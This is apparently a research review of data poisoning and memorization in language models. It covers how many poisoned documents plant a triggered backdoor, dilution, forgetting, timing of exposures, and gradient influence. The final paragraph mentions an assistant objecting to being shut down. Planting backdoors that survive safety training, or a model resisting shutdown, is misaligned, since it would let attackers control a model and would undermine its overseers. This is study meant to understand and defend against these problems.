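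To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token and measures how unpredictable the text is. The text was noticeably degraded once the trigger raised perplexity by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents never produced the behavior.

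The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell about 22-fold, but the outcome hardly changed. The behavior also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents at each model size, although the curves matched more closely with 500 documents than with 250.

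These runs can't separate the effect of a larger corpus from that of a larger model, because the two grew together, but the runs at half and double the usual data can. The table gives the results for the 600-million-parameter model, with shares calculated from the average document length.

| Poisoned documents | Total tokens | Share of tokens | Behavior learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 billion | 0.0028% | no |
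| 100 | 12 billion | 0.0014% | no |
| 100 | 24 billion | 0.0007% | no |
| 250 | 6 billion | 0.0070% | yes |
| 250 | 12 billion | 0.0035% | yes |
| 250 | 24 billion | 0.0018% | yes |

A threshold share would have to be above 0.0028%, because the first run failed, and at most 0.0018%, because the last one succeeded. No number satisfies both. The 2-billion-parameter model gives the same contradiction.

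"Near-constant" is still a stronger description than these results support. In each corpus, the number of documents needed was between 101 and 250, so it could have risen almost 2.5-fold while the data quadrupled. If the number grew with the square root of the corpus, it would only have doubled, and three doses this far apart could have missed that. The runs do rule out growth in proportion to the corpus. Comparing the smallest and largest models gives a tighter limit, since the number needed rose less than 2.5-fold while the corpus grew 22-fold.

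### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

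They used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe these results. For the German behavior, with n examples in total and β of them poisoned, it found

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for the number of poisoned examples gives

β = log[ log(n/2) / log(1/success rate) ] / log(1/0.9)

The formula depends on the size of the dataset only through the logarithm of a logarithm. For a success rate of 80%, a hundredfold larger dataset raises β by about 17%. Only this ratio is usable. The formula gives β values of 32 and 37, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiments, perhaps because the published constants are rounded. Souly and colleagues also warn that small changes to the data could produce a different formula. Their formula for pretraining doesn't include the size of the dataset.

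### Examples or training steps

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B from its halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch of 1,024 (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

When poisoned examples made up the same share of each poisoned batch, the model needed the same number of them regardless of how many clean batches came in between. It needed more in total when the researchers put more poisoned examples in each poisoned batch. They suggest that the model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that putting the same examples into fewer batches reduces the number of those steps.

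This makes sense, because ten similar examples in one batch contribute to a single update, while the same examples spread over ten batches contribute to ten updates, each computed from weights that the earlier ones have already changed. But the number of steps isn't an exact unit, since learning took slightly fewer steps when the batches were crowded. The best count lies between the number of examples and the number of steps that include at least one. This distinction hardly matters in the main experiment, because 250 documents scattered at random over billions of tokens will rarely share a batch.

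The size of each step matters as well. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

They also tested whether earlier clean training makes a model harder to change. They took versions of Pythia 6.9B from about a quarter, a half and almost the end of its pretraining, and trained each at the same learning rate on batches containing only poisoned examples. Four such batches were enough for a high success rate in all three. The last version had trained on four times as much clean text as the first, but all of it came before the poisoned examples, so the test can't show the effect of clean text that comes between or after exposures.

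### Hubble

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about memorization. Hubble is a set of public models designed for studying memorization. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of each corpus, with and without inserted texts.

The inserted texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats and benchmark questions. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller datasets. They removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the insertions to keep the counts accurate. They placed each insertion between two ordinary documents in a training sequence, without cutting it.

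Both corpora got the same insertions, about 80 million tokens in total. They made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The smaller corpus was the first fifth of the larger one, so the extra 400 billion tokens came from the same source.

For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. This held for nearly all the tasks, in all three areas tested (copyright, privacy and benchmark contamination). Bordt and colleagues had already found that training on more data reduces the effect of leaked benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization is determined by how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend adding data to protect sensitive text.

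Their results show that the number of copies is not a sufficient unit, but they don't quite establish that share is the right one. For that, 80 copies in the larger corpus would have to produce the same memorization as 16 in the smaller one. The number of copies increased by factors of four and the corpus grew fivefold, so no two conditions had the same share. Memorization might depend on something between number and share, such as the number of copies divided by the square root of the corpus size.

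The number of copies needed also depended on the measure. For Wikipedia passages in the smaller corpus, four copies significantly lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's loss, but exact reproduction increased only with 16 or more. On three benchmarks, a single copy of a question improved accuracy on it. For another set of questions, about what a pronoun refers to, the format mattered more than the number of copies. When the researchers inserted these questions into the training data as multiple-choice questions but tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

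Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies and of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Instead of 64 identical copies of a text, for example, the training data had 64 different wordings of it. When the test supplied the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases chose the missing detail correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. When the test gave only the person's name, training on paraphrases worked better than training on exact copies at high counts. This agrees with the earlier finding that varied wording helps a model use a fact outside its original context.

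The exam questions are a reason not to rely on this too much. After training on paraphrased versions, both models did no better than chance on the originals. The smaller model also could not generate personal details after training on paraphrased biographies.

### When models and data grow together

In their main comparison, Souly and colleagues enlarged the model along with the corpus, while Wei and colleagues enlarged only the corpus. If larger models need fewer exposures, the increase in model size could cancel out the effect of dilution in the first comparison.

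The Hubble models give a rough idea of how large that benefit is. For the two models trained on 500 billion tokens, the table shows how well a test based on loss could distinguish texts inserted into the training data from texts left out of it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
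| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For book passages, the larger model scored the same with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64. For biographies, it also needed roughly a quarter as many. Suppose share is the right unit, so that a corpus five times as large requires five times as many copies. Moving from the small model and corpus to the large ones would then multiply the number needed by 5/4. A researcher who compared only those two cases would find a nearly constant number of copies, even though the number needed at a fixed model size grows in proportion to the corpus.

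Larger models seem to have this advantage for any kind of text. According to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), they memorize sequences earlier in training even when the data has no statistical structure. Better modeling of language therefore can't be the only reason for the advantage.

The threshold frequency that Gu and colleagues measured for facts leads to a similar calculation, because it falls as a power of model size. From 600 million parameters to 13 billion is a factor of 21.7, so

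- the share of 250 documents falls by a factor of about 22
- the threshold falls by a factor of 21.7^1.152 ≈ 35, using the measured exponent
- the threshold falls by a factor of 21.7^1.283 ≈ 52, using the predicted exponent

The threshold falls faster than the share of the data that 250 documents make up, so if 250 documents are enough for the smallest model, they are more than enough for the largest. A fixed number of documents can therefore be enough even if there is a threshold share, as long as data grows in proportion to model size.

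On these figures, the largest model should need only 63% as many documents as the smallest with the measured exponent, or 42% with the predicted one. Since 100 documents failed for the largest model, the smallest must have needed at least 160 or 239, respectively. Both are below 250, so both exponents fit the results, but the predicted one only narrowly.

The exponent is also uncertain, since the two main experiments by Gu and colleagues imply a value of about 0.7. With that value, the threshold would fall only about ninefold, and the largest model would need about 2.5 times as many documents as the smallest. An increase of that size is at the limit of what is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues.

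None of this explains the runs in which model size stayed the same. With a fixed model and the same kind of text, the threshold frequency is fixed too, so increasing the training data from 6 billion to 24 billion tokens should quadruple the number of documents needed. In the experiment, that number rose less than 2.5-fold.

### Why extra data might not dilute a trigger

The planted behavior may have been far above its threshold in every run. Gu and colleagues found that when biographies made up more than 40% of the tokens, the training needed rose linearly as the share fell, roughly as expected if learning takes a fixed number of exposures. Below 40%, it rose sharply. If the threshold for the triggered gibberish is extremely low, all the runs by Souly and colleagues would be in the linear region, and 100 documents would have failed simply because they were too few.

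There are good reasons to expect a low threshold. All 250 documents taught the same rule, whereas Gu and colleagues split the biographies' share of the data among hundreds of thousands of people. The rule also applies to hundreds of tokens of gibberish in each document, so learning it lowers the loss more than learning a birth date does. If this explanation is right, 250 documents would stop working in a large enough corpus. The fixed-size runs covered only a fourfold range, which is too narrow to test this.

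If a trigger is so rare that it occurs nowhere else in the corpus, there are also no clean documents that train the model to continue it differently. The words of a book passage, by contrast, appear in many other sentences with other continuations. This could also explain why rare tokens made the most detectable canaries in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment.

The fine-tuning experiment with harmful requests is consistent with this idea. Souly and colleagues always included as many refusals as poisoned examples, so when they enlarged the dataset, the added examples were ordinary instructions unrelated to harmful requests. They didn't test increasing the number of refusals while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed.

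But lack of competition can't be the whole explanation. The Hubble biographies described invented people, each with a random identification number, yet adding data also weakened the memorization of personal information. The biographies did share a template, so the same phrases led to a different answer for each person, which may have created some competition.

The choice of outcome could hide some effect of dilution. In the table above, every score for 256 copies is 1.00, so a researcher who had tested only that level would have concluded that model size makes no difference. Souly and colleagues mainly tested whether models had learned a behavior, at three doses. However, they also tracked the rise in perplexity throughout training, and the curves for different amounts of clean data were similar. Dilution could still have some effect, but probably not a strong one.

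### Longer gaps between exposures

All the Hubble models used batches of about 2 million tokens, so an insertion took up the same share of its batch in both corpora, as in the bridge example. The larger corpus only added more training on other text between copies and after the last one.

The gaps were very different in the two studies. This table gives the average number of training tokens per exposure, which is the size of each corpus divided by the number of insertions.

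| Inserted text | Smallest corpus | Largest corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents, 600-million-parameter model | 24 million | 96 million |
| 250 poisoned documents, 2-billion-parameter model | 80 million | 320 million |
| 256 copies of a Hubble text | 390 million | 2 billion |
| 16 copies of a Hubble text | 6.3 billion | 31 billion |

In the fixed-size runs, a new poisoned document appeared at least every 320 million tokens on average. A Hubble text with 16 copies went 6 billion tokens or more between exposures. After the last copy, training continued for an average of about 6 billion tokens on the smaller corpus and 29 billion on the larger one. If models lose most of what they learned from an exposure over billions of tokens, but little over a few hundred million, adding data would weaken memorization of the Hubble texts and leave the planted behavior almost intact.

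This seems the most likely explanation for the fixed-size runs, because it doesn't require anything special about triggers. It also fits the German experiment. Putting up to four clean batches between poisoned ones made no difference there, but four batches are only about 8 million tokens. Wei and colleagues found direct evidence of forgetting in models that got all their insertions early in training. But the explanation is untested for triggers. The 13-billion-parameter model still learned the behavior with gaps of about 1 billion tokens, though its size may have made up for the gaps.

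A good test would keep the model the same size, insert both the poisoned documents and the passages into the same runs, and vary the corpus size at least a hundredfold. It would also need many more doses between 100 and 250. If gaps are what matter, the number of poisoned documents needed should stay flat at first and then rise as the corpus grows, and the passages should show the same pattern at similar gaps.

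### How the required number depends on what is learned

Even where a fixed number of examples is the right measure, 250 is specific to one simple behavior. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that about 50,000 documents in 100 billion tokens barely taught a model a more complex behavior, so the number needed depends heavily on the behavior. Adding clean data can also strengthen a planted behavior rather than weaken it or leave it unchanged, as *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports from fine-tuning experiments.

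Share is a more natural unit when the outcome is the overall quality of the model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the pretraining data with corrupted text, at larger shares than studies of triggers use. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a model trained the same way without the corruption. The relative increase approximately followed a power law:

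damage ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

By a simple argument, a should be 2. A small amount of corruption shifts the weights by a distance proportional to its share of the data. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance from that minimum, so halving the share should quarter the damage. But the measured exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the useful information in text comes from rare, extreme examples, and a model that learns from these is also more easily influenced by corrupted ones.

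But this law doesn't show which unit is better, because each corrupted model had the same token budget as its clean counterpart, so doubling the corrupted share also doubled the number of corrupted tokens. Both C and a changed during training, and both were higher for larger models when training length was matched to model size. The same share of corrupted text can therefore do different amounts of damage in different runs.

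## When the exposures come, and what is forgotten

Besides the eight main Hubble models, Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, varying only when they inserted the texts. For two models, they inserted the texts only in the first or second half of training, and for the other four, only in one quarter. The model trained on the texts in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end, and checkpoints saved during training indicate that models forget such texts once the exposures stop. The model trained on them in the last quarter memorized more than the main model of the same size, for which the same texts were spread over the whole run.

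Every count and share described so far is the same for all these models. Part of the last-quarter result may come from spacing, since fitting 256 copies into a quarter of the run reduces the average gap between them from about 390 million tokens to 98 million. The late texts were at a disadvantage, however, because the learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak and was already down to about a quarter of the peak when the last quarter began.

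### Measuring a gain and its loss

The main method for studying this kind of forgetting comes from Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models from saved checkpoints and added passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared word for word ten times each, once every 100 steps. Another 40 appeared on the same schedule but were worded differently each time, and 40 more appeared only once. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on ordinary text alone for another 1,500.

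At every step, the researchers computed the log-probability of a short phrase at the end of each test sentence. Some test sentences were copied word for word from a passage, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several statements. The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell. The jump took several steps because the optimizer uses momentum, which carries part of each gradient over into later updates. Chang and colleagues therefore took the highest value within 50 steps as the peak.

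They defined *effectivity* as the immediate gain from one exposure:

effectivity = log-probability at the peak − log-probability just before the exposure

*Retainability* is the fraction of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

retainability(t) = (log-probability t steps after the last peak − log-probability before the first exposure) / (log-probability at the last peak − log-probability before the first exposure)

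Suppose a phrase has a log-probability of −10.0 before the first exposure, −8.3 just before the tenth, and −8.0 at the peak that follows. The effectivity of the tenth exposure is 0.3, and the total gain is 2.0. If the log-probability falls to −9.2 after 1,000 steps on other text, 0.8 of the gain remains, so retainability is 40%.

Effectivity was highest at the first exposure and roughly constant after that. It was higher in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but it did not improve as pretraining went on. A checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one trained on about 170 billion.

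### How fast a gain fades

Retainability fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of time, so a model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the line they fitted amounts to

retainability(t) ≈ a × log₁₀(τ / t)

Here a is the fraction of the gain lost with each tenfold increase in time, and τ is the time at which none of the gain remains. For the 7-billion-parameter model at its 500-billion-token checkpoint, a was 0.25 for exact sentences from the duplicated passages, and τ was about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. On this line, 60% of the gain remains after 100 steps and 31% after 1,500.

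Duplicated passages produced larger immediate gains than paraphrased ones, but those gains faded slightly faster, and the total gain ended up about the same. At the same checkpoint, a was 0.25 after duplicates and 0.21 after paraphrases for exact sentences, and 0.25 and 0.23 for reworded ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model at a similar stage, the gain from paraphrases faded slightly faster, so the larger model's tendency to forget faster after duplication is not a general rule.

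The researchers also reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each exposure then had a larger immediate effect, presumably because the passage made up a larger share of its batch, but the gain generally faded faster. For exact sentences from duplicated passages, τ fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Most of this drop comes from measuring time in tokens, because a model with batches one-sixteenth the size makes 16 times as many updates on the same amount of text. Measured in steps, τ fell only from 25,000 to about 11,000.

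A lower learning rate slows forgetting. The 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint resumed training at less than half the learning rate of the 500-billion-token one, and it forgot the duplicated passages more slowly. When all the checkpoints trained at the same rate, this advantage disappeared.

### Facts that come up too rarely

If a fact comes up less often than once every τ steps, the model loses the whole gain from one exposure before the next, so 1,000 exposures leave it no better off than one. Chang and colleagues call τ the learnability threshold and suggest that it explains why models do badly on rare facts however long they train.

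The fitted line also gives an estimate for more frequent facts. Suppose each exposure adds the same gain g, each gain fades separately, and exposures come every d steps. Just before the next exposure, the accumulated gain is

g × a × [log₁₀(τ/d) + log₁₀(τ/2d) + log₁₀(τ/3d) + …]

where the sum stops when the terms reach zero. With a = 0.25, this gives:

| Interval between exposures | Accumulated gain before the next exposure |
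|---|---|
| τ or longer | 0 |
| τ/2 | 0.08 g |
| τ/10 | 0.86 g |
| τ/100 | 10.5 g |

These values stop rising after τ steps of training, because exposures older than that no longer contribute. The accumulated gain then depends on how often the fact appears, not on the total number of exposures. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when biographies made up 20% of the training data and their models failed to learn them even after much longer training.

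Whether a threshold exists depends on how the curve behaves beyond the data. Chang and colleagues followed the passages for about 6 billion tokens after the last injection period, and τ is about 17 times that long. If the curve is a true power law, it never reaches zero, and even very rare exposures would slowly add up.

They also measured log-probabilities and did not test whether the model could produce the facts. A fact that came up once every 105 billion tokens would appear about 56 times in the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Extrapolating from Gu and colleagues' results gave a requirement of 600 to 2,400 exposures for a model of that size. The two figures are compatible, because a model needs far fewer exposures to retain some of a gain in log-probability than to answer a question about the fact.

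### One changed row in one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tracked the effect of a single exposure until training ended. They could measure its counterfactual effect directly because they used a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained 32 copies from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, in eight groups of four. The models in each group started from the same random weights and trained on the same data in the same order, so they were bit-for-bit identical until step 199 of 9,536.

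At step 200, when the learning rate peaked, one row of a 256-row batch was replaced for three of the four models, while the fourth kept the original row. Each replacement row contained a 194-token passage surrounded by other text. One passage was about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in as the Beatles' drummer in 1964, another was about an invented session pianist named Gizmo Harrington, and the third consisted of random characters. The two prose passages had nearly the same effect on the batch's gradient.

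Speck and Shepard measured what a model had learned from a prose passage by comparing its loss on that passage with that of the model trained on the other passage. The rest of the row was the same for both. The table gives the average advantage, in nats, of the model trained on the passage.

| Passage | After 50 steps | At the end | Detection limit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
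| Real drummer | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.079 |

After 50 steps, the advantage appeared in all eight groups for both passages. At the end, neither figure was significantly different from zero. The detection limit is the size of effect that the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting.

For the pianist, the original gain was 1.6 times the limit, so the comparison would probably have detected it if it had lasted in full, but could have missed a remaining gain of up to about 0.025 nats, or 64% of the original. For the drummer, the limit is almost twice the original gain, so the comparison could easily have missed a gain that had not faded at all. The results are good evidence of some forgetting for the pianist's passage, but they don't establish that either gain disappeared. On the line fitted to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, about a tenth of a gain would remain after that many steps, far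 too little for this experiment to detect.

The changed row also had a lasting effect that did not depend on its content. By the end, the distance between the weights of a model with a changed row and those of its unchanged twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different random starts. This distance was almost the same for all three passages, including the random characters. The two versions therefore never converged again, even though the advantage on the passage was no longer detectable. The largest final difference in loss between a changed model and its unchanged twin was on a passage that the changed model had not trained on. A researcher who compared only those two models could have mistaken general drift for memory.

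Banaei and colleagues did detect an average gain of 0.023 nats per token from one copy at the end of training. But their documents appeared during the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, and averaging over thousands of documents made much smaller effects detectable.

### Late exposures and small updates

Late exposures have had less time to fade, but in most runs they also come when the learning rate is lowest. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, compared these effects in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' questions, and put canaries among about 10,000 training examples. Each canary was a question from an invented customer, with a four-digit code that appeared only in the expected response. Each of the 64 canaries appeared eight times, all within the first, middle or last fifth of training.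 The table gives their median canary exposure scores, out of a maximum of 13.29.

| Placement | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, later canaries scored higher, as one would expect from forgetting. With cosine decay, earlier canaries scored higher, because the last ones arrived when the updates were very small.

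Hubble also used cosine decay, yet its models memorized late texts best. The length of training probably explains much of the difference. The fine-tuning run had only 313 steps, so the model had at least 250 steps to forget canaries from the first fifth. Hubble's models had at least 36,000 steps to forget texts inserted in the first quarter. Hubble's learning rate also never fell below a tenth of its peak.

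Schwarzschild and colleagues tested spacing in a model that also processes images, using canaries that appeared twice. Under cosine decay, canaries with 125 updates between appearances scored higher than those with 16, even when the final appearance came at about the same point. Spacing may have helped, but the wider gap also put the first appearance earlier, when the learning rate was higher.

A canary's score also depended on the other canaries in the training data. In the banking experiment with a constant learning rate, the median score was 3.36 when every canary appeared four times. When other canaries appeared more often, the score of those that appeared four times rose to the maximum. The canaries all had a similar format, so the frequent ones may have taught the model to associate customers with codes. Wei and colleagues found little interference between different categories of inserted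 text in pretraining, so the effect may be limited to texts that closely resemble one another.

### Clean training after a planted behavior

Triggered behaviors also fade. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia to switch to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. In a separate test near the end of pretraining, they used five poisoned batches followed by clean ones, and the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, much as Chang and colleagues found for facts. Clean training also made the behavior more precise, as the model quickly stopped switching languages after phrases that only resembled the trigger.

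How fast the behavior faded depended on how many poisoned examples were in each poisoned batch and how often those batches came. In three versions of the experiment, the behavior started at nearly the same strength but faded differently. In one version it faded faster at first than in another, yet had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps, so a single decay rate can't describe both curves. Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which teaching method makes the behavior last longest, because they have only three cases.

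In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning and found that 100,000 clean examples afterward reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. More surprisingly, 20 poisoned examples had some effect at the beginning of a shorter run but not at the end, although the learning rate was constant. Forgetting alone would make the later examples more effective. Fine-tuning on clean examples first seems to have made the model harder to poison, but they can't explain how.

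The content of the later training also matters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers were enough to bring the German trigger's success rate below 30%. These examples directly opposed the planted behavior, whereas most ordinary text is irrelevant to it. But this may not work for every behavior. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that some planted behaviors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

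### A time-weighted count

A count could allow for timing by giving each exposure a weight:

time-weighted count = sum over exposures of (learning rate at the exposure / peak learning rate) × retainability(steps since the exposure)

If the learning rate is constant and the model forgets nothing, every weight is 1 and the sum is the number of exposures. If training lasts much longer than τ, only the exposures in the last τ steps count. When a text is spread evenly through training, the number of those exposures is proportional to the text's frequency. The number of exposures and the token share are therefore two extremes of the same measure, at least for texts of equal length.

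The next table applies this formula to two invented runs, using the line with a = 0.25 and τ = 25,000 steps. The long run has 50,000 steps and ten exposures, and its cosine schedule ends at a tenth of the peak learning rate. The short run has 313 steps and eight exposures, all at the middle of the stated fifth, and its cosine schedule ends at zero.

| Run and placement | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay |
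|---|---|---|
| Long, first quarter | 0 | 0 |
| Long, evenly spread | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Long, last quarter | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| Short, first fifth | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Short, middle fifth | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Short, last fifth | 5.8 | 0.1 |

The formula gives the same order as the Hubble timing runs and both columns of the banking experiment. Only the order is meaningful, because the forgetting curve comes from a different model and neither memorization nor the canary exposure score necessarily rises in proportion to the count.

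The formula can also be used to roughly check the earlier suggestion that forgetting explains why dilution affected the Hubble texts and the planted gibberish differently. With a constant learning rate and evenly spread exposures, the number of exposures needed to keep the count the same depends on the run's length relative to τ. For duplicated passages, τ was about 40 billion tokens in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo and 105 billion in the larger one. With the first value, lengthening a run from 6 billion tokens to 24 billion, as in the poisoning runs with 600 million parameters, would require 1.9 times as many exposures. With the second, lengthening it from 100 billion to 500 billion, as in Hubble, would require five times as many.

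Both figures fit the results, since the number of poisoned documents needed rose less than 2.5-fold. But the agreement depends on the choice of τ. For paraphrased passages in the smaller OLMo, τ was only 13 billion tokens, which would raise the first figure to 3.3 and contradict the experiment. For the results to fit in the poisoning runs with 2 billion parameters, τ would also have to be about 75 billion tokens or more.

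A time-weighted count requires the learning rate at every step and the position of every relevant document. Both are available before training starts if the developer has fixed the schedule and the data order. The forgetting curve is much harder to get. It varies with model size, batch size, the kind of test, and whether later text contradicts what the model learned or is irrelevant to it. Forgetting also slows at low learning rates, so the count should probably weight the elapsed steps as well.

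Adding up separate contributions is also a simplification, because the first exposure had the largest effect in Chang and colleagues' experiment, and canaries affected one another in fine-tuning. An exposure can also contribute almost nothing. When Schwarzschild and colleagues left the code visible in the customer's question, the model learned to copy it, so when they hid the code, the median canary exposure score was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances.

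The Hubble timing models would allow a test that takes fairly little compute, since their checkpoints are public. A researcher could fit a forgetting curve to the models that got their insertions in the first two quarters of training, then predict how much the other models memorized.

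## Gradient influence as a unit

Gradient influence gives each exposure a weight that depends on the text, the query and the state of the model. The time-weighted count gives two exposures the same weight if they come at the same point in training, even though a page that states when a bridge opened teaches a model more about the date than a page that only mentions the bridge.

### From one step to a score

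A gradient contains one number for each weight. In the simplest kind of training, a step on one example z subtracts η times z's gradient from the weights, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the effect on a query q is

change in loss on q ≈ −η × (gradient of q · gradient of z)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results. It is positive when the changes that make z easier to predict also make q easier to predict, and negative when they make q harder.

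Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these effects over every step that uses the example. Their score, called TracIn, is

TracIn(z, q) = sum over steps using z of (η / b) × (gradient of q · gradient of z)

Here b is the number of examples in the batch, and both gradients come from the model as it was at that step. A higher score means that z did more to lower the loss on q.

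If η, b and the dot product c are the same at every exposure, the score after n exposures is n × ηc / b, which is proportional to n. Counting exposures therefore amounts to assuming that each one moves the model equally far in an equally useful direction.

A hypothetical model with two weights shows what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose the query "When did the bridge open?" has the gradient (2, 1), the learning rate is 0.01, each batch holds one document, and the gradients stay the same between steps.

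| Document | Gradient | Dot product with the query | Drop in the query's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page stating the date | (3, 2) | 8 | 0.08 |
| Page mentioning the bridge | (1, −1.5) | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Ten such pages | – | 5 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated manual | (3, −6) | 0 | 0 |

One page that states the date has more influence than ten that mention the bridge, although a search for the bridge's name would count all eleven equally. The manual has the largest gradient, but its effects through the two weights cancel out.

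The approximation works well for a single step. In a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. A long run has too many steps to replay, so they propose a version that uses a few saved checkpoints, as if the model had trained on the example once at each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this shortcut can make the estimates less accurate. The idealized form of TracIn assumes batches of one example and an optimizer without momentum, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic.

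### Estimating what removal would do

TracIn describes what an example did during a particular run. An influence function estimates what would happen if training had left the example out:

influence(z, q) = (gradient of q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of z)

Dividing this by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in q's loss after removing z. The gradient of z gives the direction z pushes the weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how steeply the training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the push on weights that the rest of the training data holds firmly in place. The gradient of q then converts the remaining shift in the weights into a change in the query's loss.

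In the two-weight example, suppose the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The page stating the date then scores 2 × 3 / 4 + 1 × 2 = 3.5. Each page that only mentions the bridge scores 2 × 1 / 4 − 1 × 1.5 = −1. These pages looked slightly helpful before the correction, but now they look harmful. The correction can therefore change the sign of a score as well as its size.

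The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which language models rarely do. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, since an 8-billion-parameter model would have one with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers replace it with one of several approximations:

- *Gradient similarity* leaves the Hessian out and compares the gradients directly.
- *K-FAC* approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion numbers with 34 million. EK-FAC is a refinement that needs another pass through the data.
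- *TrackStar* first divides each number in the gradient by its typical size, so that a few unusually active weights don't dominate. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers and reduces the directions that are common to many examples, such as those produced by the wording of a question template. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length.

TrackStar's last step scales each gradient to length 1. This keeps documents with large gradients from topping the results for every query, but the scores no longer represent amounts of loss. If the raw gradients in the two-weight example are scaled this way, the page stating the date scores 0.99 and each of the others scores 0.12. Ten of the others now add up to 1.24, more than the page stating the date. Scaled scores can be used to rank documents, but they shouldn't be added up like exposures.

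### Early results in large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was spread over many training sequences, so a typical output did not come from memorizing a handful of them. They also examined a response in which an assistant objects to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but had little connection to its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequences included a science-fiction scene about a lonely computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

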